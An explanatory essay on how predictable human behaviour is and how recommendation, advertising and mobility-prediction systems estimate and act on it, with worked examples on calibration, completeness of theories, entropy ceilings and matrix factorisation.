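# How predictable human behaviour is, and what this means for learning systems that act on it

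## What it means to predict and act on a person's behaviour

Predicting behaviour means using information available beforehand to estimate what a person or group will do. Friends, shopkeepers and insurers have long done this. Learning systems, which are programs that derive their rules from past records instead of having a programmer write them, now do it too. They estimate the chance that someone will click on a video, buy a product or miss a loan payment, and many then act on the estimate, for example by showing the video or sending an offer.

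Predictability is how accurately an outcome could be predicted from a stated set of information. For example, a man's wife may be almost certain what he will order for dinner, while the waiter can only guess. So the question "how predictable are people?" has no answer until someone specifies the behaviour and the information.

### A feed with two videos

Suppose a system is choosing which of two videos to put at the top of Nina's video feed: a lesson in baking bread or a clip of two celebrities quarrelling. It estimates a 30% chance that she will click the lesson and a 10% chance that she will click the quarrel. The system shows her the video with the higher estimate, records whether she clicks, uses the result to adjust its rule, and repeats the process with the next pair.

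The facts used to make such an estimate are called its features. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of Facebook's short-video feed, lists the main features (Meta calls them signals) used to predict whether a person will click on a video: the videos she has recently liked, watched, shared or commented on, how recently she has watched any, how often other people have viewed this one, and who made it. It lists nine other predictions, including how long she will watch, whether she will press "like", and whether she will hide the video.

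A feature has to be something the system knows when it predicts, which is easy to get wrong. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. A member who lingers on one post is more likely to linger on the others she sees in the same visit. The training records contain all of those posts, so a model could learn to rely on lingering that, in real use, would not have happened yet. The engineers removed the problem by shuffling the order of posts within each visit.

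LinkedIn's feed also runs the cycle of predicting, acting and observing, for 1.2 billion members. For each candidate post, the model predicts the likelihood of several actions, such as a long look or a comment. The system combines these likelihoods into one score, using weights that the company sets, and ranks the posts by score. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily with the newest interactions. The models train only on posts that the feed showed to somebody, so the system's earlier choices determine what it can learn later. In Nina's case, the feed records whether she clicked the bread lesson but nothing about the quarrel.

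### Scoring the predictions

A system forms its rule from past showings, which are its training data. The rule can fit coincidences in that data that will not recur, so researchers score it on held-out data, showings that they kept from the system while it was learning. Choosing the best of several thousand models creates the same problem, because part of the best model's score is luck. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to predict hundreds of facts about American teenagers and their families. The study therefore used separate data for training the models, choosing among them and scoring the chosen one.

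A score needs something to compare with. The usual baseline is a rule that predicts the average every time. Say there are 100 held-out showings and viewers clicked on 20 of them, the same rate as in the training data. The baseline predicts 20% for each. The model predicts 10% for half of the showings and 30% for the other half, and viewers turn out to have clicked on 5 of the first fifty and 15 of the second. Count a click as 1 and no click as 0, take the gap between each prediction and what happened, square the gaps and add them up:

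- Baseline: 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2² = 16
- Model: (5 × 0.9² + 45 × 0.1²) + (15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) = 15

R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, is one minus the ratio of the two totals:

R² = 1 − 15/16 ≈ 0.06

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model predicts no better than the average would. On held-out data, the value can fall below zero if the model predicts worse than the average.

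With an R-squared of six per cent, the model nearly fails at forecasting single clicks. Some of the remaining error may be irreducible, meaning that no rule using these features could remove it. But the model also identifies a group of showings in which clicks are three times as common as in the rest. A feed that could fill its top place only with videos from that group would collect 30 clicks per hundred showings instead of 20, so a company can benefit greatly from predictions with a low R-squared.

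The model in this example is also calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Viewers clicked on 10% of the showings to which it gave a 10% chance of a click, and on 30% of those to which it gave 30%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the mathematics, uses the standard example of a weather forecaster, in which it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu also point out that calibration guarantees little. A forecaster who always gives the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is the baseline above, although it is useless for choosing between two videos. Two calibrated forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain, because each number is an average over a different set of days. A model can also be calibrated over a whole population but badly wrong for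 a small group within it.

Skill is how much better a model predicts than a simple baseline. The term comes from meteorology, where forecasters compare an elaborate model with the assumption that tomorrow will be like today, or like the historical average for the date. Cantrell and colleagues calculate it as the model's R-squared minus the R-squared of a rule that uses a single feature. The result depends heavily on the choice of rule, as their work on height shows. Their best model for height at age fifteen had an R-squared of 0.62, while a rule that used only the child's sex reached 0.33, so the skill was 0.29. When they added the child's height rank at age nine to the rule, it also reached 0.62, and the model no longer had an advantage.

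### Four questions about one viewer

Clicks make it easy to confuse four questions: what Nina will do, what people do on average, what she would do if the feed acted differently, and what she wants. In the example, the four answers differ.

Suppose that, across all viewers, 25% click the quarrel when the feed shows it and 12% click the bread lesson. If the system knows nothing about a viewer, the quarrel is the better guess, but for Nina the bread lesson is. Both guesses rest on averages, since Nina's 30% is itself an average over showings that the model doesn't distinguish from hers. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation, and doctors who sorted their patients into other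 categories could have arrived at a different one. Höltgen argues that calibrated probabilities give the number of events to expect in a set, but not which ones will occur. So if Nina scrolls past the bread lesson, that alone is no evidence that 30% was wrong.

Suppose that Nina already follows the baker. If the feed did not show her the lesson, she might well go to his page anyway, and the chance of her opening it that evening would still be 28%. Showing it adds two percentage points. Showing the quarrel adds the full ten, because she would never have gone looking for it. The feed therefore influences her more by showing the quarrel, even though it predicts that she is more likely to open the lesson. The intervention effect is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. No record of Nina's clicks contains this effect, because on any one evening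 she either sees the lesson in her feed or does not.

Companies measure such differences with A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to two versions of a system and compare the groups. When LinkedIn tested its new ranking model against the old one this way, Hertel and colleagues found that time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares together rose by 3.52%. This is evidence about what members would do under a different system, which even perfect accuracy on held-out data could not have supplied. These figures are averages, and the effect on any one member could be larger, absent or negative.

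Suppose Nina had meant to be asleep by ten. Then she wanted neither video, and the feed had no way to record that, since a click registers only a choice among the things on the screen. Economists do infer preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference, but it relies on assumptions that a late-night feed may not meet.

The obvious alternative is to ask people. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests had marked as a match, only 48.3% were a match by the viewers' own account. A model trained on the survey answers raised this figure to 63.2%, which still leaves more than a third of the supposed matches wrong. Answering a survey is also a form of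 behaviour, and the answers come only from people willing to stop scrolling, though Meta adjusts its figures for those who do not reply. Nina could also truthfully give the bread lesson full marks for matching her interests and still wish that she had gone to bed.

### Prediction and freedom

A machine's ability to predict people does not show that people are like machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2026) uses himself as an example. His friends know he dislikes alcohol, so they can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant. He still faces a choice when the waiter comes, and the choice is up to him. His friends can predict his order because he acts for reasons they understand. Similarly, Nina's clicks on baking videos are fairly predictable because she likes to bake.

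The argument is old. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill observed in *A System of Logic* that people don't feel less free because their close friends are sure how they will act, and that they sometimes resent it when their friends are in doubt. Mill also made the much stronger claim that anyone who knew a person's character and circumstances completely could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. Click prediction does not depend on this claim. Philosophers disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. *Compatibilism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lays out the dispute. A model that gives Nina a 30% chance of clicking does not help settle it.

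People seem to be troubled by how a prediction is used more than by the prediction itself. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, gave participants stories about a future brain scanner that predicts every decision perfectly. Most participants still credited the people in the stories with free will and responsibility, except when the technology also let someone manipulate the decisions. The study records intuitions and cannot establish what freedom is, but the participants' distinction is sensible. Knowing what a friend will order is different from using that knowledge to change the menu. A feed does some of both, because it predicts what people will choose and uses those predictions to change what they are offered.

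### Where such systems act today

Feeds like those of Facebook and LinkedIn are the most familiar systems that predict people's behaviour and act on it. Advertising systems work similarly, estimating the chance that a person will click or buy and using the estimate to help decide which advertisement she sees. Public services also use predictive models. Cantrell and colleagues name child protection, criminal justice, education and medicine among the high-stakes fields.

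The newest case is the personal agent, an AI assistant that carries out tasks through its user's own accounts. Meta released one called Muse on 8 September 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, later that month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. Dots were first offered to subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to those paying $20, and to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Both products can read a good deal about their users, including the emails, logins and calendar events mentioned in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

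An agent of this kind takes instructions, which a feed mostly does not. But an instruction to order the week's groceries leaves the brands, quantities and price open, so the agent has to guess what the user would have picked, or what she would want if she thought about it. This guess is also checked less strictly than in a feed, where Nina has to click before the bread lesson plays. An agent with permission to pay can buy first, and there is evidence of a wrong guess only if she notices and objects. If she keeps the wrong coffee because returning it is a nuisance, the purchase is recorded the same way as a correct prediction.

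## How predictability is measured and what limits it

In the early 1950s, Bell Labs researchers David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine to predict people who were trying to be unpredictable. Shannon's was a simplified version of Hagelbarger's. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) gives the rules from Shannon's memo. The machine secretly predicts whether the player will move a lever left or right before the player moves it. The machine scores a point if the prediction is correct, and the player scores if it is wrong. Shannon's machine looked for patterns in the player's earlier moves and predicted that they would continue. For example, a player who has just won twice with "left" may have a habit of switching.

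A player who decided by tossing a coin would win half the points in the long run, whatever the machine did. So if the machine keeps winning more than half, the player's moves must contain regularities. But the score doesn't show how many there were, because a machine that wins 55% of the points may have found nearly all of them or missed most of them.

### Coin flips made by people

Measuring how much a predictor has missed requires knowing how well the best possible predictor would do. Coin flips that people make up are one of the few cases where this can nearly be calculated. For *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017), the researchers hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make up eight flips at a time. Participants had 30 seconds per string and were promised payment only if a computer could not confidently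 identify their flips as human-made. Removing people who kept repeating the same string left 21,975 strings from 471 people.

These people switched between heads and tails slightly too often, with 52.7% of flips differing from the one before, compared with 50% for a real coin. They also wrote too few long runs and too few strings with far more of one side than the other. The next flip was easier to predict after some short patterns. It was heads 60% of the time after tails-heads-tails, but only 44% of the time after heads-tails-heads.

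In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) used these strings to test how well anyone could predict the eighth flip from the first seven. There are 128 possible sequences of seven flips, so there were about 170 strings for each. The researchers made a table with one row per sequence and recorded how often heads came next, a method they call table lookup. With enough strings in every row, no other rule that uses only the first seven flips can do better.

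Always predicting a 50% chance of heads gives an average squared error of 0.25. The table's error on held-out strings was 0.2441, only 2.4% lower. People trying to imitate a coin therefore do it rather well, at least judging by seven flips.

### Irreducible error, model error and chance

The table's 0.2441 is an estimate of the irreducible error, the error that the best possible rule would still make with the information given. When errors are squared, that rule is to predict the average outcome among all cases with the same features. Any other rule adds further error, called model error. A better model can remove model error, but lowering the irreducible error requires new information about each case.

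The word "irreducible" is therefore a little misleading. The figure of 0.2441 is the irreducible error for someone who knows only the seven flips. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that knowing how fast people typed their strings might improve the predictions. If it did, the irreducible error would be lower for someone who also knew the typing speed.

Irreducible error is also different from chance in nature. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with her hand. The outcome is already fixed, but a person who hasn't seen the coin can only guess. His error is irreducible given what he knows, and it disappears when she lifts her hand. Some human behaviour may involve chance that would remain even for an observer who knew everything beforehand, but an irreducible error calculated from seven flips, or from any other short list of features, can't show whether it does.

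### How much of the achievable improvement a model captures

Once researchers have an estimate of the best achievable error, they can calculate a model's completeness:

completeness = (baseline's total error − model's total error) / (baseline's total error − best achievable error)

A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that matches the best possible rule scores 100%.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich put a value on 50 lotteries. Each lottery had two possible outcomes, and students reported the sure amount that they considered equally good. The features were the two amounts and their probabilities. The baseline predicted that students would value each lottery at its average payout. Its competitor was prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, which allows people to distort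 probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. The table had one row per lottery and predicted the average answer. The average squared errors were:

- Baseline: 103.81
- Prospect theory: 67.38
- Table lookup: 65.58

Prospect theory's completeness is therefore

(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 ≈ 95%

Its error is still large. It typically misses by 8.2 units of money (the square root of its mean squared error), compared with 10.2 for the baseline. But even the table misses by 8.1, because students disagreed about what the same lottery was worth and a rule based only on the lottery has to give the same prediction for all of them. A better formula with the same inputs could therefore barely reduce the error. Expected utility theory, an older account without the distorted probabilities, reached only 11%.

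Information about the students improved the predictions more. In a second test, the researchers sorted the students into three types by their answers to five of the lotteries, then predicted their answers to the other 45. The best achievable error was 55.45. The comparison with 65.58 is rough because the two tests used somewhat different sets of answers, but it suggests that knowing five of a person's answers reduced the error far more than any improvement to the theory could.

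For the coin flips, by contrast, the better of two behavioural models, both of which assume that people expect streaks to reverse, had an error of 0.2492. Its completeness is (0.25 − 0.2492) / (0.25 − 0.2441), or about 14%. (The paper's introduction gives 24%, which doesn't match the errors the paper reports.) Predicting from only the number of heads in the first seven flips captured 59% of the achievable improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms came close to the table's accuracy when given features that earlier research had already identified. This suggests that theorists had found roughly the right features but combined them poorly.

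So the size of a model's error alone doesn't show how good the theory is, or whether it explains one set of data better than another. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied games in which two players each pick one of three actions without seeing the other's choice. They tested a model that assumes players differ in how many steps they reason about each other. In these games, it always predicted the best reply to an opponent who picks at random. The model's completeness was almost the same in two sets of games, at 68% and 67%, although it was wrong 49% of the time in the first set and 44% in the second. The table was also wrong less often in the second set, 34% of the time compared with 41% in the first.

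A model can achieve high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. The version of prospect theory used here has four adjustable numbers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted this version to randomly generated patterns of answers. On a scale where 0 means that a model can fit any pattern and 1 means that it fits them no better than a simple baseline, prospect theory scored 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes. Its 95% completeness could therefore partly reflect flexibility.

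In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) checked this using lotteries from the same Zurich experiment. Einsiedler drew the adjustable numbers from the range found in earlier studies instead of fitting them to the students' answers. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. This is good evidence that the theory predicts how people value simple lotteries, although about a third of its apparent success came from tuning it to these students.

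### When the lookup table fails

A lookup table needs many cases in every row. When Fudenberg and colleagues rebuilt their coin-flip table from a tenth of the strings, fewer than 20 were left for each opening, and the table's error rose to 0.2592, worse than always predicting 50%. Anyone who took that figure as the irreducible error would have concluded that the flips were completely unpredictable. A less extreme shortage of data is harder to notice, but it still makes the best achievable error look higher than it is, and so makes existing theories look more complete than they are.

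Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by asking many people the same question. Liang points out that data from ordinary life rarely have this form. Nina, the viewer choosing between a bread lesson and a celebrity quarrel, may have watched thousands of videos, and probably no other viewer has watched the same ones in the same order, so a dataset of viewing histories would have about one person for each history.

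The usual substitute is a flexible learning algorithm that can generalise from similar cases, such as Centaur, a language model trained on choices from psychology experiments. But the algorithm's error is only an upper bound on the lowest achievable error. If a theory predicts as accurately as the algorithm, both may have missed the same regularity. Researchers can also simulate a population, as some have done for births, and know the ceiling because they wrote the rules. That ceiling applies to real people only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

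### From uncertainty to a ceiling on accuracy

Records of where people go are especially hard to put in a table, because the history grows with each new location. Researchers have instead measured how uncertain such a sequence is and used that to calculate an upper limit on how accurately it can be predicted.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible places have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. Two equally likely places give one bit, four give two bits, and a certain outcome gives zero. The entropy rate of a sequence is the average uncertainty about the next entry for someone who knows all the earlier ones. If a man strictly alternates between home and work, each place makes up half of his record, so someone who knew only these proportions would have one bit of uncertainty about where he is. But the entropy rate is zero, because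 his current place determines the next.

Nobody can observe the entropy rate directly. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of the field, explain the standard way of estimating it, which comes from the Lempel–Ziv family of methods for compressing files. These methods save space by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy, so a repetitive file shrinks more. The estimate works through a record one position at a time and finds the shortest stretch beginning there that has not occurred before. In the record "home, work, home, work, café", the shortest new stretch from the third position is "home, work, café", with a length of three. For a record with n entries,

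entropy rate ≈ log₂ n / average length of the new stretches

A person with strong routines goes for long stretches without doing anything new, so their estimated entropy rate is low. The estimate is guaranteed to reach the true value only as the record becomes infinitely long.

The next step uses Fano's inequality, a theorem of information theory. If S is the entropy rate and N is the number of possible places, the ceiling on the share of correct predictions is the value Π that solves

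S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (N − 1)

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last term measures the uncertainty that remains when the guess is wrong, assuming all the other places are equally likely.

If a person has ten possible places and one bit of uncertainty per step, no method can predict the next place correctly more than about 86.5% of the time. When Π is 0.865, the first two terms come to 0.57 and the last is 0.135 × log₂ 9, or 0.43, which makes one bit in total. If a method were right more often, there would be less than one bit of uncertainty, even with the remaining chance spread evenly over the other nine places.

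The real limit may be far below this ceiling. Suppose the person goes from every place to one of two others, with equal probability. The entropy is also one bit per step, but no method can predict the next place correctly more than half the time. Xu and colleagues describe a refinement by Smith and colleagues, who counted only the places that a person could reach in one step. This reduces N from ten to two in the example, and the formula then gives exactly 50%.

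### Where people will be and where they will go

In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Chaoming Song and colleagues applied this method to people's movements. They used three months of phone records from 45,000 people and took the nearest phone mast as each person's location, which placed people within an area of about three square kilometres. Xu and colleagues recount that the ceiling on predicting where a person would be in the next hour was about 93%, and that it was nearly the same for people who travelled widely as for those who stayed close to home.

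The 93% figure is an upper limit on how accurately people's movements can be predicted, not an accuracy that any method had achieved. It also combines the question of how long someone will stay in a place with the question of where they will go next. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) separated the two.

Location data from the phones of 604 participants in a study of students in Copenhagen gave a similar ceiling of 95.5%, using hourly steps and areas about the size of Song's. A rule that always predicts that the person will stay put was right 88.3% of the time. All other information about a student's habits could therefore have added at most about seven percentage points.

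Measured predictability depends on the time step as much as on the person. When Ikanovic and Mollgaard divided the map into 400-metre squares, predicting that a person would stay in the same square was right about 70% of the time with four-hour steps, the longest they used, and 91% with fifteen-minute steps, the shortest. With one-second steps, that prediction would almost never be wrong. A researcher can therefore make people look almost perfectly predictable by shortening the time step.

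To remove this effect, Ikanovic and Mollgaard recorded only changes of place, so that a night at home counted once. The ceiling for predicting the next place was then 71.1%, for the same students who had seemed 95% predictable. A simple Markov model, which looks only at where a person is now and predicts the place that has most often followed it, was right 39.8% of the time.

The next place here means any place other than the current one. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, analysed data from the same Copenhagen study and found a similar ceiling of 68%. They also found that 20–25% of moves were to places the student had not visited before during the study. A rule that chooses only among places already in a person's record will get all of these moves wrong, so on average it cannot be right more than 75–80% of the time,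 however regular the person's other habits are. To do better, it would need other information, such as a message arranging to meet at a new restaurant.

### Models that beat the ceiling

If these ceilings were correct, no model could beat them in the long run, but some have. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, calculated ceilings for three sets of location records and then trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier in a sequence. The best network's accuracy was well above the ceiling each time:

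| Records | Calculated ceiling | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 50% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva | 65% | 78% |
| Beijing | 43% | 70% |

Kulkarni and colleagues mainly blame the compression estimate. It relies on exact repeats, most of which are short, so it misses regularities that link distant parts of a record. It counts these as uncertainty, which makes the entropy rate too high and the ceiling too low. They also argue that Fano's inequality assumes that movements have no long memory. This seems to be a mistake, since the derivation by Xu and colleagues takes the whole history into account. The theorem holds, but it gives the wrong ceiling when the entropy rate is inflated. The gaps between the ceilings and the networks' scores are so large that they may also partly come from differences between the sequences used for the ceilings and those used to score the networks.

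A test in *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (Han, Sun and Zheng, 2018) points to the same fault. The task was to predict which stretch of road a driver would take next. The compression method gave an accuracy limit of about 82%, even after the researchers had adapted it to road data, but a recurrent network had already reached 87.8%. They explain that the method's estimate approaches the true entropy rate very slowly and from above, so it makes the limit too low. The bias is worst when there are many possible places and the records are short. The average trip in their data covered only 35 stretches of road, in a city with tens of thousands or more.

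Missing data is another reason to doubt the estimates. Phone records show where people are only when they use their phones, so Song and colleagues had to extrapolate from incomplete histories. Ikanovic and Mollgaard tested their own version of this extrapolation by deleting entries from complete records, and found it reliable only when no more than half the entries were missing. They report that Song and colleagues had accepted records with up to 70% missing.

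The method can err in two main ways. Fano's inequality can put the ceiling too high, because it assumes that all the other places are equally likely when a guess is wrong, and the compression estimate can put it too low. Nobody knows which error is larger for Song's 93% or for the 71% from Copenhagen, so neither figure is a reliable limit. The comparison with "stay put" is more reliable, because the 88.3% is a simple count of correct predictions.

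### Can anyone know the final limit?

Each ceiling so far applies to a particular set of information, such as seven flips or a record of past places. There might also be a final limit, which would remain after people had collected every relevant fact and found the best way to use it. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can know what it is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

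1. How well anyone can predict an outcome depends on the information available.
2. The error of a prediction has four sources: features that are missing or badly measured, outcomes that are badly measured, a model that differs from the true relationship, and chance that no knowledge could remove.
3. Researchers observe only the total error. To work out how much of it is chance, they would have to know that they had eliminated the other three sources.
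4. They cannot know this, because nobody can say what data people will be able to collect or how powerful algorithms will become.
5. Therefore nobody can know the final limit.

This is convincing for most human behaviour. In the students' case, for example, a researcher who knew only the lotteries could have mistaken 65.58 for the final limit, but five more answers from each student would have reduced the error considerably. Yan and Rahal give the larger example of epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. Hardly anyone thought of measuring these changes on a large scale until recently.

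However, the argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not apply to limits for a fixed set of information, which the coin-flip table estimates quite well. Yan and Rahal write that it is impossible to claim whether things are "predictable", but their premises support only the more modest advice they end with, which is to speak tentatively about how predictable things are with current data and technology.

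The accuracy a model achieves on enough held-out cases is also a lower bound on the final limit for that task. Once a network could predict a driver's next stretch of road 87.8% of the time, it was no longer reasonable to claim that the limit was 82%. We can't observe an upper bound in the same way, because a failure to predict something may only mean that nobody has found the right data yet.

More information doesn't necessarily improve prediction. An extra fact can't make the best possible rule worse, but it may not make it better either. The players' shoe sizes, for example, presumably wouldn't help in Shannon's game. Even if the error keeps falling as facts accumulate, it could level off far above zero. Yan and Rahal accept that some data may be impossible to collect and that some outcomes may be truly random. They also suggest that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict,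 which their argument allows but gives no reason to expect.

In some special cases, people do know the limit from theory. Suppose one of Shannon's players moves the lever left or right according to the decay of a radioactive atom, with both directions equally likely. On the standard understanding of quantum physics, no earlier information would let anyone predict the moves more than half the time. Few people make decisions this way, but the example shows that the premise about future data and algorithms isn't true of every outcome.

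The final limit on predictability also depends on how far ahead the prediction must be made. A camera pointed at the player's hand could predict nearly every move a fraction of a second ahead, but that is a much easier task than the one Shannon set his machine. Similarly, Yan and Rahal note that someone's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the third from now. The exact question matters too, since predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when.

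A company that runs a feed already knows which action it wants to predict, what it has recorded about the viewer, and that the prediction must be ready when the page loads. To decide whether to pay for a better model or for new data, it needs only a rough estimate of the lowest error it could achieve with the data it has.

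## How click and recommendation models use repeated behaviour

Click and recommendation models rely mainly on three regularities. People repeat their past behaviour, people with similar histories tend to act alike, and circumstances such as the time of day or an item's position on the page shift most people's behaviour in the same direction.

Some repetition is so reliable that predicting it hardly takes a model. Netflix's homepage has a "continue watching" row for unfinished films and series, which *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix's recommender, doesn't count as a recommendation. Similarity between people helps a system predict whether someone will like things they haven't tried yet. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Joe, who likes three films. The system finds three other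 people who liked the same films. All three also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends it to Joe first, then *Dune*, which two of them liked.

Context helps predict clicks even when the system has no information about the person. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) report in *Ad Click Prediction* that click rates on Google's search advertisements differed between countries and between searches, so the average changed within a single day.

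### From features to a ranking

Google's system used logistic regression to predict clicks on advertisements. The features include words in the search and in the advertisement. There may be billions of possible features, but a typical showing of an advertisement has only hundreds. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the feature makes a click more likely and negative if it makes one less likely. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the sum into the probability of a click.

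The sum is the log-odds of a click, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. This formula converts it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a feed uses this method, and the weights for a baking video, the time of day and the place on the page add up to log-odds of −3. The chance of a click is then 1 / (1 + e³), or 4.7%. If having watched this baker before adds 1.2, the log-odds for a viewer who has done so rise to −1.8 and the chance to 14.2%. Adding 1.2 always multiplies the odds by 3.3, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The same feature would raise a 50% chance to 77%.

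Logistic regression adds up a separate weight for each feature, so it can't represent a viewer who watches baking only at weekends unless an engineer adds "baking at the weekend" as a feature. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes one solution, which was to combine logistic regression with decision trees. The trees sort cases by a series of questions, so they can pick out such combinations. The combined model performed more than 3% better than either method alone.

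To learn the weights, the model needs a penalty for bad predictions. The usual one is log loss. If p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, then

log loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A prediction of 14.2% has a log loss of 1.95 if the viewer clicks and 0.15 if she doesn't. For a prediction of 4.7%, the losses are 3.05 and 0.05. If returning viewers click 14.2% of the time, the average loss is 0.41 for the higher prediction and 0.47 for the lower one. Predicting the true rate gives the lowest average loss.

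After each showing, the model adjusts the weights of the features that were present, in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the prediction. If the prediction was 14.2%, a click raises the weights in proportion to 0.858, and no click lowers them in proportion to 0.142. If viewers click 14.2% of the time, the many small decreases cancel the few large increases, and the weights settle. The predictions therefore tend to match the actual click rate, at least on average. Google also corrected the predictions afterwards, because wrong assumptions or missing features can leave them systematically too high or too low.

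Calibration matters less if a feed only ranks videos by their chance of a click, since predictions that are all double the true values still give the right order. It matters much more in advertising, where the system multiplies the probability of a click by the price offered for it. Suppose one advertiser offers £1 per click and has a 4.7% chance of getting one, while another offers 40p and has a 14.2% chance. The second advertisement is worth more per showing, at 5.7p compared with 4.7p. If the model underestimated the second advertisement's chance at 10%, its estimated value would fall to 4p and the less valuable advertisement would win.

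### Unreliable for one click, reliable for a million

A feed can use this model's click probabilities to choose what to show, without a yes-or-no prediction. If the model had to predict yes or no, it would predict "no click" even for the returning viewer and miss every click she made. But a million showings with a 14.2% chance each should bring about 142,000 clicks, and if the showings are independent, chance will typically move that total by only about 350. A million showings with a 4.7% chance each would bring only about 47,000, so choosing the better million gains the company roughly 95,000 clicks.

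Errors cancel like this only if they are independent. If a football final draws viewers away for the evening, all the predictions are too high at once, and adding more showings doesn't reduce the error.

The achievable log loss also depends on how common clicks are. Even a perfectly calibrated model with no way to tell showings apart has a log loss of 0.69 when half of them lead to a click, but only 0.10 when 2% do. Companies therefore often report normalised entropy, which *Memento* (2026), a paper on Meta's advertising models, defines as

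normalised entropy = model's average log loss / log loss of always predicting the average click rate

A value of 1 means no improvement over that baseline, and lower values are better. At Meta's scale, even small reductions matter. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026) reports that the company's advertising engineers conventionally treat a reduction of 0.05% as material.

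### Matrix factorisation and the Netflix Prize

Finding people like Joe becomes difficult when most people have rated few of the same films. Matrix factorisation avoids direct comparisons by describing every person and every film with a short list of numbers. Koren and colleagues give this formula for person u's rating of film i:

predicted rating = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and bᵢ and bᵤ are how far the film's ratings and the person's ratings tend to be above or below that average. In the paper's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more, and Joe is a critical viewer who tends to give 0.3 stars less. The predicted rating is therefore 3.9 stars, before adjusting for Joe's taste.

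The last term accounts for taste. The list qᵢ contains the film's scores on several factors, and the list pᵤ shows how much the person likes each one. The model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose *Titanic* scores 1.0 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle, and Joe's numbers are −0.6 and 0.4. The term is then (1.0 × −0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.4, and the prediction falls to 3.5 stars.

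Training the model doesn't require labels for qualities such as romance or spectacle. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to reduce the sum of the squared error on known ratings and a penalty for large numbers. The penalty keeps predictions for someone who has rated only three films from depending too heavily on those ratings. In Koren and colleagues' analysis of Netflix's data, the most important factor separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious films with strong female leads. The next separated quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones.

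The data came from a contest that Netflix, then a DVD rental company, announced in 2006. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films, which covered about 1% of the possible customer-film pairs. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict ratings it had withheld with an error at least 10% below that of its own system. It measured the error in stars, using root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

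*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives an error of about 1.05 for a baseline that predicts each film's average rating, and 0.9525 for Netflix's system on the test set. The winning team reached 0.8567 in 2009, cutting the baseline's squared error by about a third, compared with 18% for Netflix's system.

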